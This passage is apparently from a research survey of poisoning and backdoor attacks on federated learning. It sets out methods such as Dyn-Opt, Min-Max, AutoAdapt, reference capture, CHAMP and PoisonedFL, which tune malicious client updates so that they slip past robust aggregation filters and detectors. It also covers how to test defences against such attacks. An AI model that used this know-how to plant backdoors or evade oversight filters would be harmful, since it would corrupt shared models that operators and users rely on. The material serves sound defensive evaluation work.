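The experiment uses a shift of 1, which is larger than the formula allows with so few attackers. The formula assumes that the attacker has to capture the median, but the attack degraded the trimmed mean without doing so.

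The attacker can also train a backdoored model and clip any parameter that differs from the honest mean by more than $z\sigma_j$. With $z = 0.2$ and 12 malicious clients out of 51, a pattern in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image triggered the backdoor in 81% of cases under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, compared with 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 8 percentage points under the three robust rules, a drop that an operator training a new model might not notice.

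A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) asked whether its main message was a tautology, since it shows that defences fail outside their own assumptions. The objection is partly right, because robust rules limit error relative to the spread of honest updates, and the attack does not violate those limits. But an operator has no reason to expect a small spread, and the paper's experiments show that it can be large enough for the attack to work even when all clients draw their data from the same distribution.

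### Attacks tailored to one rule

*A Little Is Enough* uses the same shift whatever rule the server runs. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) instead posed their attacks as optimisation problems and applied them to four robust rules. According to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, Fang and colleagues tailored the problem only to Krum and used one shared rule of thumb against the trimmed mean and the median. Researchers often call the Fang attack Stat-Opt, for static optimisation. Against Krum, it starts from the honest mean and moves every parameter by $\gamma$ in the direction opposite to the mean's sign, starting with a large $\gamma$ and halving it until Krum selects the result.

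Repeatedly halving $\gamma$ until Krum accepts it can leave the attack with a value well below the largest one Krum would accept. For example, if Krum accepts any $\gamma$ up to 0.9, a search that tries 1.0 and then 0.5 stops at 0.5.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr improved on this with an attack often called Dyn-Opt, for dynamic optimisation. Each malicious client sends

$$u = \bar g + \gamma\, p$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean of the honest updates that the attacker knows or estimates, and $p$ is a chosen harmful direction. After finding an accepted $\gamma$, the search goes back up in smaller steps until it closes in on the largest one. In the example it would try 0.75, which passes, then 0.875, which also passes, and would end near 0.9.

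For Multi-Krum, "accepted" means that it includes all the malicious updates in its average. For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker looks for the $\gamma$ that moves the output farthest from $\bar g$.

The direction $p$ matters as much as the size. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions: opposite to the honest mean, opposite to the sign of that mean at each parameter, and along the negative of the honest standard deviations. When they attacked Krum on handwritten digits, the first direction raised accuracy by 4.7 points and the second lowered it by 24.1. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the third lowered accuracy the most, by 36.8 points, compared with 14.2 for the first and 16.3 for the second. An evaluator who tries only one direction may pick a weak one and overestimate the defence.

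An attacker can choose an attack direction by testing the options in a simulation. For an attack with 20 malicious clients, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr simulated a small federation of 20 honest and four malicious clients and tried each direction there. The direction that did the most harm in the simulation also did the most harm in the real attack.

**Without knowing the rule.** For attackers who don't know the rule, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replaced its test with a general one. Most rules distrust updates that are far from the others, so their Min-Max attack takes the largest $\gamma$ for which the malicious update is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

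$$\max_i \lVert u - g_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

A variant called Min-Sum compares sums of squared distances instead and usually keeps the malicious update closer to the honest updates. If all honest updates vary equally and independently, Min-Max allows a shift of about one standard deviation in every parameter, roughly three times the 0.34 derived above. If one honest client has unusual data, the distance limit increases and the attacker can shift the malicious update further.

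The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed on CIFAR-10 when 10 of the 50 clients were malicious and could not see the honest updates. The model was AlexNet, an older image classifier.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Stat-Opt | Dyn-Opt | *A Little Is Enough* | Worse of Min-Max and Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 19.8 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 11.2 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 31.7 |
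| Bulyan | 66.9 | 11.8 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 12.9 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.6 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 39.5 |

Stat-Opt and Dyn-Opt both use knowledge of the aggregation rule, but Dyn-Opt did two to three and a half times as much damage. A test that used only Stat-Opt would have shown the trimmed mean losing 13 points of accuracy, when Dyn-Opt could make it lose 45. Under Dyn-Opt, Krum's accuracy fell to 10.4%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

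Keeping the rule secret gave little protection. The attacks in the last column don't use knowledge of the rule, but they did almost as much damage as Dyn-Opt against Multi-Krum and slightly more against Bulyan and the median. Hiding the honest updates also made little difference for most rules. The main exception was Krum, where Dyn-Opt can fine-tune the single update that Krum will select. On a larger image classifier using Krum, Dyn-Opt lowered accuracy by 49.1 points when the attacker could see the honest updates and by 32.2 points when the attacker could not.

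*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces an attack called Trapsetter and reports that it reduces accuracy by a further 8 to 10% compared with earlier attacks. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises Stat-Opt, Dyn-Opt and *A Little Is Enough* for coordinating malicious clients within each round but not across rounds.

### Automating the search for acceptable updates

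For a backdoor, the attacker has to train the malicious model rather than just shift the honest mean. The usual method adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\text{Loss} = \alpha\, L_{\text{attack}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{stealth}}$$

The first term rewards a working backdoor and good accuracy on ordinary inputs. The second penalises differences from honest models in whatever the filter measures. Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that this standard "adaptive attacker" is too weak to test a defence properly, because the weight $\alpha$ is a fixed guess.

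A toy problem shows why the attacker's loss weight $\alpha$ is hard to choose. Suppose the most harmful value of an update is 3, the honest mean is 0, and the filter accepts anything up to 1. If the attacker minimizes $\alpha$ times the squared distance to 3 plus $1-\alpha$ times the squared distance to 0, training settles at $3\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the attacker sends 1.5, and the filter rejects it. With $\alpha = 0.2$, they send 0.6, which passes but uses only 60% of the permitted range. The best weight here is 1/3, but in a real model the attacker can find the best weight only by repeated trials.

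The method that Krauß and colleagues propose, AutoAdapt, treats the filter's limits as constraints and adjusts their weight during training. It uses a standard technique called the augmented Lagrangian. Write the filter's limit as $c(u) \le 0$. While the update is outside the limit, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}}(u) + \lambda\, c(u) + \frac{\rho}{2}\, c(u)^2$$

and after each pass increases $\lambda$ by $\rho\, c(u)$. A larger violation therefore leads to a larger penalty in the next pass. In the toy problem, $L_{\text{attack}}$ is $(u-3)^2$ and $c(u)$ is $u - 1$. Starting with $\lambda = 0$ and $\rho = 2$, successive passes give 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, approaching the limit of 1 without anyone having to guess a weight.

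AutoAdapt can handle several limits at once, including ranges with a lower and an upper bound. This matters because some defences combine several measures, such as length and direction, on the assumption that an attacker cannot satisfy them all. Krauß and colleagues report that AutoAdapt outperformed the fixed-weight method, got past a selection of defences and made tests up to 15 times faster. They assume an attacker who knows the server's code and the details of the defence, and who controls a minority of the clients in each round.

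To withstand this kind of attacker, a defence must ensure that any update the filter accepts carries at most a weak backdoor. A failed AutoAdapt run does not prove that a defence achieves this. The technique has firm guarantees only for convex problems, and neural network training is not convex, so the optimiser may miss a harmful update that the filter would accept.

### Attackers that do not communicate

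In all the federated learning attacks described above, the malicious clients pool information or coordinate their updates. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, argue that keeping up this communication across thousands of devices would take a lot of resources and be easy to detect. In their attack, also called XFED, each compromised client works alone. It knows only its own data and training code and the shared models the server has sent it, which is less than the weakest attacker in the table of knowledge levels knows.

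The client computes an honest update, then adds a predefined harmful direction multiplied by a scale that it estimates from the sequence of shared models. The scale must be large enough to affect the model but small enough to keep the update within the range of honest ones.

The attackers act independently during training, but their coordination takes place beforehand. Mouri and colleagues imagine malware that infects many phones and gives them all the same goal, and their definition of "non-collusive" doesn't count knowledge built into that code as sharing.

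This design should also defeat filters that flag similar updates. The malicious clients in *A Little Is Enough* and Dyn-Opt send identical vectors, while each XFED client starts from its own honest update, so the malicious updates differ from each other much as honest ones do. Mouri and colleagues report that XFED got past eight defences on six datasets and did more damage than six earlier attacks. If so, a defence that passes tests only by detecting identical updates may not withstand attackers who vary theirs.

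*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the edge of the accepted region and classifies defences by how they treat updates near it. Defences with a hard boundary, such as Multi-Krum, exclude every update outside it. Those with a soft boundary gradually reduce an update's influence, and those with a semi-soft boundary use features such as similarity to other updates to identify suspicious updates and weaken them.

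For a hard boundary, their attack, BAPerturb, solves

$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_m} \sum_i \big(1 - \cos(u_i, c) + \gamma \lVert u_i - c \rVert\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos(u_i, c) \ge \cos\theta_{\min}, \;\; \lVert u_i - c \rVert \ge M$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the accepted region, which the attacker approximates with the server's output from the previous round, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between direction and distance. This formulation makes the update look as normal as possible while keeping it at least a distance $M$ from the centre, whereas the common one maximises harm subject to acceptance. The attacker then slightly changes the direction of the result, for example by flipping the signs of some parameters, and relies on the effect adding up over many rounds.

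Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on three image datasets against 13 aggregation rules and concluded that it is a significant threat despite these rules. They measured attack success as one minus the model's accuracy, which includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. A model with 60% clean accuracy would show 40% attack success with no attacker present, so readers need the clean accuracy to interpret the figures.

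### Which defences held

Fang and colleagues adapted two defences against data poisoning and found that one worked against their own attack in some cases. In that defence, the server uses a robust rule to combine the updates with and without each client, tests both resulting models on validation data, and drops the clients whose updates do the most harm. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr broke it by having every malicious client send an enormous update. The robust rule removes these updates whether or not one is left out, so leaving one out hardly changes the result. The malicious clients therefore score about the same as the honest ones, and the server accepts some of them, whose updates ruin the model. On Purchase, a dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 2.7%.

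Other defences held on some data and failed on the rest. Adaptive federated averaging, or AFA, discards updates whose direction differs unusually from a weighted average. When the attacker knew the rule and saw the honest updates, Dyn-Opt cost it these amounts of accuracy:

| Dataset | Honest clients' data | Accuracy without attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Similar | 96.5 | 2.5 |
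| Purchase | Similar | 91.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Similar | 66.8 | 47.0 |
| FEMNIST | Different | 84.6 | 77.0 |

An evaluator who tested AFA only on the first two datasets would have called it robust. But AFA failed on CIFAR-10 even though that dataset was also divided evenly among clients, so similar client data was not enough to protect it.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed a defence called divide-and-conquer, or DnC. Like a strong aggregator, the server filters updates along the direction of greatest variance, but it uses only a random subset of the parameters and removes a set number of updates. It repeats this with other subsets and averages only the updates that survive every time. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, DnC lost at most 6.1 points of accuracy under the attacks they tested, including one built for DnC, compared with 36.8 for Multi-Krum.

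The improvement was smaller on the easier datasets. DnC lost at most 1.8 points on Purchase and 1.9 on the digits. The paper compares these with losses of 11.6 and 4.4, which match its results for the median, but another defense, AFA, lost only 3.4 and 2.5. DnC's guarantee also assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. On FEMNIST, where clients' distributions differ, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr claim a substantial advantage only against attackers who cannot see the honest updates.

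A clean root dataset, as in FLTrust, helped against XFED, but Mouri and colleagues reject it because they think a server in federated learning should not hold any client data. An operator can collect the few examples needed without using any client's data, which weakens their objection. But a root dataset alone does not make a filter safe, as the adaptive attack on PVBRF-ID showed.

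## Testing against attacks that adapt over many rounds

Attackers who target a known filter usually work out a new attack each round, so an evaluator can test the attack in one round. But one round is too short to test a defence that judges the current round by past ones, because the attackers helped to produce those past rounds. It also gives attackers no time to learn from the shared model, which the server sends them throughout training.

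### FLDetector's predictions start from the attacker's own updates

FLDetector scores clients by how far their updates depart from its predictions and removes the high-scoring group. It predicts client $i$'s update in round $t$ as

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $g_i^{\,t-1}$ is the client's previous update, $w_t$ is the shared model and $\hat H^t$ is the estimated Hessian.

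FLDetector performed well in its original tests. The paper reports results on FEMNIST for four attacks and four aggregation rules, with 28% malicious clients. The false negative rate was zero in all 16 combinations, and the false positive rate was zero in 12 of them and never above 0.20. On CIFAR-10 with the coordinate-wise median, an untargeted attack lowered the model's accuracy from 65.8% to 27.8%, and FLDetector restored it to 65.9%.

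The attackers in those 16 combinations did not try to match the prediction. The paper also proves that malicious clients have higher expected scores than honest ones, but only if the malicious clients simply reverse their honest updates and all clients' data come from the same distribution.

*FLDetector* does include an adaptive attack, and concludes that the detector withstands it. Each malicious client minimises

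$$\lambda\, L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\lambda)\,\lVert g_i^{\,t} - \hat g_i^{\,t} \rVert$$

The weight $\lambda$ is fixed, as in the adaptive attacks that Krauß and colleagues consider too weak for testing a defence. The client also estimates the Hessian from its own data, although it doesn't need to. The server computes its estimate from past shared models and aggregates. A client that takes part in every round has all those models, and if it knows the learning rate, it can work out each aggregate from two successive models. It can therefore calculate the server's prediction for its own next update.

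Khan and colleagues built their attack around that prediction. Each malicious client sends

$$g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) + P$$

The vector $P$ points in a harmful direction, chosen by one of the methods Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used for single rounds. Its length is the average prediction error across clients, so a malicious client's error is exactly average.

Suppose, for example, that eight of ten clients are honest and have prediction errors of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The last two have unusual data. The two malicious clients each deviate by 0.4, the average of the honest clients' errors. If the server splits the ten scores into two groups, the higher group contains only 0.8 and 0.9, so the server removes two honest clients and keeps both attackers.

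The deviations can also accumulate, because each prediction starts from an update that already contains the previous $P$. If the direction stays the same and the Hessian correction is small, a malicious update drifts by 20 over 50 rounds even though its prediction error never exceeds 0.4 in any round. FLDetector checks how far a client's update is from its predicted value, not how far it is from the other clients' updates, so the aggregation rule has to limit the distance between clients' updates.

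The table gives the error rates that Khan and colleagues measured with 5% to 20% malicious clients. In FedSGD, each client sends the gradient from one batch of data, while in FedAvg it trains for longer before sending an update. The last column, calculated from their error rates, gives the malicious share of the remaining clients in the runs that began with 20% malicious clients.

| Dataset | Training | False negative rate | False positive rate | Malicious share after removal |
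|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | FedSGD | 0.80–1.00 | 0.39–0.48 | 31% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | FedAvg | 1.00 | 0.01–0.02 | 20% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | FedSGD | 0.30–0.60 | 0.52–0.62 | 16% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | FedAvg | 1.00 | 0.00–0.06 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedSGD | 0.00–0.35 | 0.21–0.37 | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 0.67–1.00 | 0.13–0.23 | 17% |
| FEMNIST | Either | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20% |

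On MNIST with FedSGD, the detector made the federation less safe by removing 45% of the honest clients and none of the attackers, which raised the malicious share from 20% to 31%. On FEMNIST it flagged no clients, so its detection accuracy would be 0.95 if 5% of clients were malicious.

The attack did not always work. According to the paper's text, the false negative rate was above zero in all cases except one, but the table shows two exceptions, both on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD. FLDetector caught every attacker in those two cases, where 5% and 10% of clients were malicious, but it also wrongly flagged 21% and 37% of the honest clients, respectively.

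The FEMNIST rows are weak evidence about adaptation because FLDetector also missed every attacker on that dataset under an ordinary attack. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports the same failure on varied client data. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST rows are stronger evidence because Khan and colleagues found perfect detection on both datasets under the ordinary attack.

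The table shows which clients escaped detection but not how much harm they did, because Khan and colleagues don't report the accuracy of models trained with those clients. They do show how detection errors affect an operator's later attempt to repair a model. An attack had lowered a FEMNIST model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and FedRecover raised it to 74%. When the researchers set both detection error rates to 0.3, FedRecover raised it to only 67%.

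FLDetector's restart procedure creates another risk. When FLDetector first flags any clients, the server removes them, restarts training and, as the paper describes it, stops looking for more. If those clients are all honest, the attackers face no detector for the rest of training, so an evaluator should continue the attack after the restart.

### Reference capture

Attackers can manipulate a filter more directly if it compares updates with a stored reference. Aljumaily and colleagues tested a version of PVBRF-ID that used the previous round's aggregate as its reference, which saves the operator from collecting clean data. Attackers whose updates are accepted in one round can shift the reference for the next. The researchers call this feedback loop reference capture.

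Suppose a model has two parameters. Seven honest sites always send the update (1, 0), which is also the first reference, and three sites are malicious. The filter accepts an update if it is at most 3.5 times as long as the reference and its cosine with the reference is not negative. The attackers send updates with 95% of the permitted length and a cosine of 0.02, almost at right angles to the reference.

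| Round | Reference | Each attacker sends | Honest sites accepted | Average, used as next reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.07, 3.32) | 7 of 7 | (0.72, 1.00) |
| 2 | (0.72, 1.00) | (−3.27, 2.46) | 7 of 7 | (−0.28, 0.74) |
| 3 | (−0.28, 0.74) | Any update that passes | 0 of 7 | Chosen by the attackers |

The attackers turn the reference a little further each round. By the third round, the cosine similarity between the honest update and the reference is −0.36, so the filter rejects every honest site. A test that stopped after the first round would have recorded no rejections of honest sites.

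The full experiment ended similarly. With three attackers among ten sites, the filter rejected 97% of honest updates and macro-F1 fell to 0.017. With two attackers, the filter rejected 85% of them.

| Rule | Macro-F1, 2 of 10 malicious | Macro-F1, 3 of 10 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.393 | 0.046 |
| Filter, previous aggregate as reference | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Filter, clean root dataset as reference | 0.677 | 0.640 |

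With two attackers, the captured filter did far more harm than no filter, because plain averaging at least kept the honest updates. Even without an attack, this version showed warning signs. It rejected 21% of honest updates and reached a macro-F1 of 0.670, compared with 0.706 for plain averaging.

The clean root dataset, 1,500 traffic records withheld from training, prevented the collapse. Both filters in the table use the same limits on length and direction, so the difference between their results comes from the reference. One passage in the paper says sites cannot see the clean reference, but the protocol publishes its direction. The clean reference worked because attackers could not move it. It did not need to be secret, since the simulated attackers already knew it.

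### Learning from the shared model whether an update got through

Attackers can also adapt to a filter they know nothing about. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an attack called Chameleon Poisoning, or CHAMP, that plants a backdoor using only the malicious client's own data and the shared models it receives. The client examines each new shared model for signs that its last update got past the filter, then decides how much to disguise the next one.

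To read those signs, the client trains six small reference models on its own data. Three are clean, and three learn from data in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the images in one class carry the trigger and a false label. The client then trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs on triggered images. When it applies this classifier to the shared model, the share of triggered images that indicate a backdoor is the signal $v_t$, between 0 and 1. The client trains its next update with the loss

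$$L = L_{\text{pois}} + \alpha_t\, L_{\text{prox}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \bar v_t$$

Here $L_{\text{pois}}$ rewards the backdoor, $L_{\text{prox}}$ penalises distance from the last shared model, and $\bar v_t$ is the average signal over the last three or five rounds. If this average is 0, $\alpha_t$ is 1 and the client disguises its update as much as the method allows. If it is 0.8, $\alpha_t$ falls to 0.2 and the client concentrates on the backdoor. The weight changes during training, so the attacker does not have to guess it.

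A client could instead measure directly how often the backdoor works. McGaughey and colleagues tried this and found that the update passed the filter quickly but was then too conservative, because the backdoor's success rate remained low at first. They argue that their classifier detects a backdoor before it starts to change the model's answers.

McGaughey and colleagues ran their experiments with ten clients, one of them malicious, and similar data on every client. They report that attack success against nine defences was on average 47.07% higher than with ordinary data poisoning. This figure is in percentage points, since averaging the differences in their results table over both datasets gives 46.9 points. An average relative increase could not be calculated, because ordinary poisoning had zero success against Bulyan on Fashion-MNIST.

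The average combines very different results. On CIFAR-10, attack success against Krum rose from 3.1% to 100%, and against multi-Krum from 1.4% to 83.0%. Against the defences RFA and FoolsGold, success rose by less than three points, because ordinary poisoning already worked almost as well against them as against plain averaging. The coordinate-wise median held up better, with attack success rising from 18.4% to 29.4% on CIFAR-10 and falling slightly on Fashion-MNIST. McGaughey and colleagues explain that rules like this one, which treat each parameter separately, make it harder for the client to tell whether its update had any effect.

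The 47-point figure also overstates what an attacker who doesn't know the defence could expect. The researchers tried three ways of measuring distance in $L_{\text{prox}}$ and reported the best for each defence, a choice such an attacker cannot make. The measure they recommend for this situation, Huber loss, gives an average rise of about 38 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 43 when the best measure is used for each defence. Comparing CHAMP with ordinary poisoning also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from feedback and how much from disguise alone.

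Some systems give attackers this feedback directly. PVBRF-ID publishes an accept or reject decision for every site in every round, so that sites can check whether the average included their updates. An attacker could use these decisions to find a secret but fixed limit. If the limit on update length is between 0 and 8, one malicious client can halve the remaining range in each round and know the limit to within 0.01 after ten rounds. Three clients trying different lengths at once would need five rounds. A secret limit therefore protects a model only briefly if clients learn the outcome of each attempt.

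### Pushes that add up instead of cancelling

In many attacks, malicious updates from different rounds partly cancel each other out. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) measures this with the flipping rate, the share of parameters that the malicious updates push up in one round and down in the next, or vice versa.

Researchers trained a digit classifier using a trimmed mean, with one fake client for every five genuine ones. Under the attack by Fang and colleagues, the flipping rate was about 10% for nearly all of the first 1,000 rounds, and the model made many errors. The rate later rose above 40% and the model recovered, even though the attackers could see every honest update. An evaluator would therefore have found serious damage at round 1,000 but almost none in the final model.

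A simple calculation shows how much flipping matters. Suppose the malicious clients move the model by $a$ in each round, and each parameter's direction reverses independently with probability $f$. After many rounds, $T$, the typical distance moved is

$$a\sqrt{\frac{T(1-f)}{f}}$$

With no reversals, the distance is $aT$. In the earlier example, one escaped update moved the model by about 0.012 per round, or 12.3 over 1,000 rounds. With a flipping rate of 10%, the same pushes would move it by about 1.2, and with a rate of 40%, by about 0.5.

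Xie and colleagues' attack, PoisonedFL, removes the reversals. Before the attack begins, the attacker randomly chooses a direction, up or down, for each parameter, and all the fake clients keep to these directions throughout training. Xie and colleagues observed that moving a model far enough in a random direction badly reduces its accuracy, so the attacker does not need to search for a harmful one.

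The attacker adjusts only the size of its malicious updates, not their direction. It estimates the size of genuine updates from past shared models, then tests whether the shared model has been moving in the chosen direction. If the attack had no effect, each parameter would match that direction with a probability of one half. In a model with a million parameters, a match of 50.2% would be four standard deviations above chance, so the attacker can detect even a small effect. If it finds none, it assumes that the server is filtering out its updates and makes them smaller.

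Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL broke eight defences across five datasets and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing. In most cases it did more damage than earlier attacks that had access to every genuine client's local model. FLDetector was ineffective because it treats consistent updates as evidence that a client is honest, and an attacker who sends nearly the same update each round is easy to predict with its formula.

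The researchers also tried a defence designed to counter the PoisonedFL attack, which looks for clients whose updates keep the same directions for too long. They evaded it by reversing a small, random part of the directions in each round, with little loss of effect. If 10% were reversed, each parameter would still receive 80% of the original push on average. The defence would have looked successful if tested only against the unmodified attack.

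### What each attack needs and what would deny it

All four attacks use information that clients receive during normal training, so secrecy offers limited help. The last column gives the countermeasure that most directly removes what each attack depends on.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What would deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack on FLDetector | Successive shared models, the learning rate, and the average prediction error or an estimate of it | Judging updates against something other than the client's own past updates |
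| Reference capture | The previous aggregate, and updates long enough to turn it | A reference computed from clean data that attackers cannot change |
| CHAMP | The shared model after each attempt, ordinary data from the class it targets, and computing power for the reference models | Selecting each client too rarely for it to learn from its attempts |
| PoisonedFL | Many fake clients and a series of shared models | Checks that make fake clients hard to enrol |

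The server cannot withhold the shared model, because clients need it for training, but it can choose a small random sample of clients each round so that any one client sees few successive models. This would weaken the feedback in CHAMP, although an attacker with many clients could pool the models they receive. Sampling also leaves FLDetector without the history it needs, which is why Khan and colleagues consider the detector incompatible with cross-device training.

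Encrypting updates in transit would hide the honest clients' prediction errors, which Khan and colleagues let their attacker see. The attacker could still estimate the average from the clients it controls, though less accurately if those clients' data were unusual.

Checking who enrols matters most against PoisonedFL, which needs no genuine device or data. A limit on the number of malicious clients is of little use if anyone can add more. Fake members are much harder to introduce into a federation of ten known companies, but an intruder could still take over a real member. Aljumaily and colleagues exclude both fake sites and tampering with the root dataset from their threat model, so an operator who relies on their results has to prevent both by other means.

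## Choosing the data, clients and attackers for a test

Even a strong adaptive attack gives a misleading result if the rest of the test is badly chosen. An easy dataset can hide a defence's weaknesses, and a useful defence can look worthless if the attacker is given more clients than anyone could plausibly control. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers for such choices and identified six common pitfalls. They then re-tested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover to see how much these choices matter.

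| Choice | How common it is | How the defence tends to look |
|---|---|---|
| An easy dataset | About 30% rely on MNIST | Better than it is |
| The same mix of data on every client | About 50% | Better |
| A slow training algorithm | About 40% use FedSGD | Worse |
| Small federations only | 76% don't test cross-device training | Often worse, but its running costs stay hidden |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | Better |
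| Only overall accuracy reported | 96% give no results for individual clients | Better |

Khan and colleagues warn that these six pitfalls create a false sense of security. But their re-tests show that two of them can make a defence look weaker than it is, so correcting a pitfall won't always lower a defence's score.

### Easy and hard datasets

MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, is so simple that a model can learn it well even under attack. Khan and colleagues ran the Stat-Opt attack against the trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients and FedAvg training. They report that accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST and by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere they give the MNIST fall as slightly larger, from 98% to 96%.

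A small loss of accuracy on MNIST may therefore have nothing to do with the defence. Before testing any defence, the evaluator should run the attack against plain averaging. If the attack does little damage, that combination of dataset and attack can't distinguish good defences from bad ones.

The dataset also affects detection. Khan and colleagues made three datasets slightly harder by adding small errors to the images or labels, then ran FLDetector on them. It caught every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging an honest client, but flagged no clients on FEMNIST. They explain that the FEMNIST clients hold different people's handwriting, so honest updates lie far apart and a malicious one can go unnoticed among them.

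This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since FLDetector's own paper reported no missed attackers on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues used 300 clients, each with its original data, and added errors that the earlier test may not have had. To make a detection rate reproducible, a report therefore needs to give the number of clients, how the data were divided among them, and any changes to the data, as well as the dataset's name.

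FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack, also did better on simple data. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 it ended 11 and 19 points below the original accuracy.

It is also useful to compare a method with one that uses fewer resources. In one test, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch on the honest clients with the same amount of communication reached about 80%. FedRecover also needed about 200 GB to store past updates for one MNIST experiment.

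### Dividing the data among clients

MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't come with clients, so the evaluator has to divide the images among simulated ones. The simplest method gives every client a random sample of the whole dataset. About half of the surveyed papers do this, although it keeps honest updates close together and makes malicious ones easier to spot.

Researchers commonly use one of two methods to make clients' data differ. Fang and colleagues' method, which Khan and colleagues call FCJ, assigns clients to as many groups as there are classes and gives each group a larger share of one class. With CIFAR-10, 100 clients and a bias of 0.5, each client gets 500 images, about 250 from its group's main class and about 28 from each of the other nine. The ten clients within a group hold nearly the same mix of classes.

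The second method draws each client's share of every class from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. A smaller value of its parameter $\alpha$ makes the shares less even. Some clients get many images and others few, and many lack some classes. Khan and colleagues show that this kind of split resembles real federated datasets more closely.

The choice of method makes a large difference under attack. Researchers trained a model on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean and measured its accuracy with and without the Stat-Opt attack.

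| Division of the data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under Stat-Opt | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCJ, bias 0.1 (nearly even) | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| FCJ, bias 0.9 (very uneven) | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha$ = 0.1 (very uneven) | 86% | 59% | 27 |

Without an attack, accuracy was about the same under the two very uneven divisions. But the attack lowered accuracy three times as much under the Dirichlet division as under the other. Dyn-Opt, the stronger attack, lowered accuracy under the Dirichlet division to 51%, a loss of 35 points. A paper that tested only Stat-Opt on the FCJ division would have reported a loss of 9 points.

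*BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), found that published studies set $\alpha$ to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. They also differ in whether the server weights clients by dataset size and whether malicious clients share one dataset. Results from two papers with different settings can't be compared directly, even if both used CIFAR-10 and a Dirichlet division.

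### The training algorithm and the length of training

FedSGD learns slowly because each update comes from a single batch of data. In Khan and colleagues' tests, FedAvg needed 5% to 20% as many rounds as FedSGD.

An attacker has fewer chances to poison a model that trains in fewer rounds. With FedAvg, the MNIST model reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds and lost about two points under Stat-Opt. With FedSGD, training ran for 2,000 rounds and accuracy fell from 92% to 80%. MNIST, which Khan and colleagues call "intrinsically robust", is therefore robust only when training is fast.

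Some researchers recommend fast algorithms for future tests, and most operators would use one anyway. But if an operator keeps training a model on new data for months, a fast algorithm won't reduce the time attackers have. The test should run for as many rounds as the real system will, because attacks such as PoisonedFL build up their effect over time.

Dao and colleagues found that a high server learning rate helped the attacker plant a backdoor faster, but also helped honest updates erase it once the attack stopped. With a low rate of 0.1, the backdoor took hold slowly and lasted longer. The first version of their paper recommends a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. Because the rate affects both how quickly a backdoor takes hold and how long it lasts, evaluators should measure attack success during the attack and for some time afterwards.

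### Which clients take part, and when

In cross-device training, attackers take part only in the rounds for which the server selects them. Many attack papers assume a schedule that is more convenient for the attackers. Some let them join every round or at fixed intervals, while others let them attack once with greatly enlarged updates.

The attack schedule can reverse the ranking of defences. Dao and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and a server that drew ten clients per round. In the repeated attack, malicious clients poisoned the model whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds. In the single attack, they took part in only one round and scaled up their updates to replace the shared model. The figures are average attack success rates over the last 30 rounds of the attack, for the same fixed trigger.

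| Aggregation rule | Repeated attack | Single scaled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
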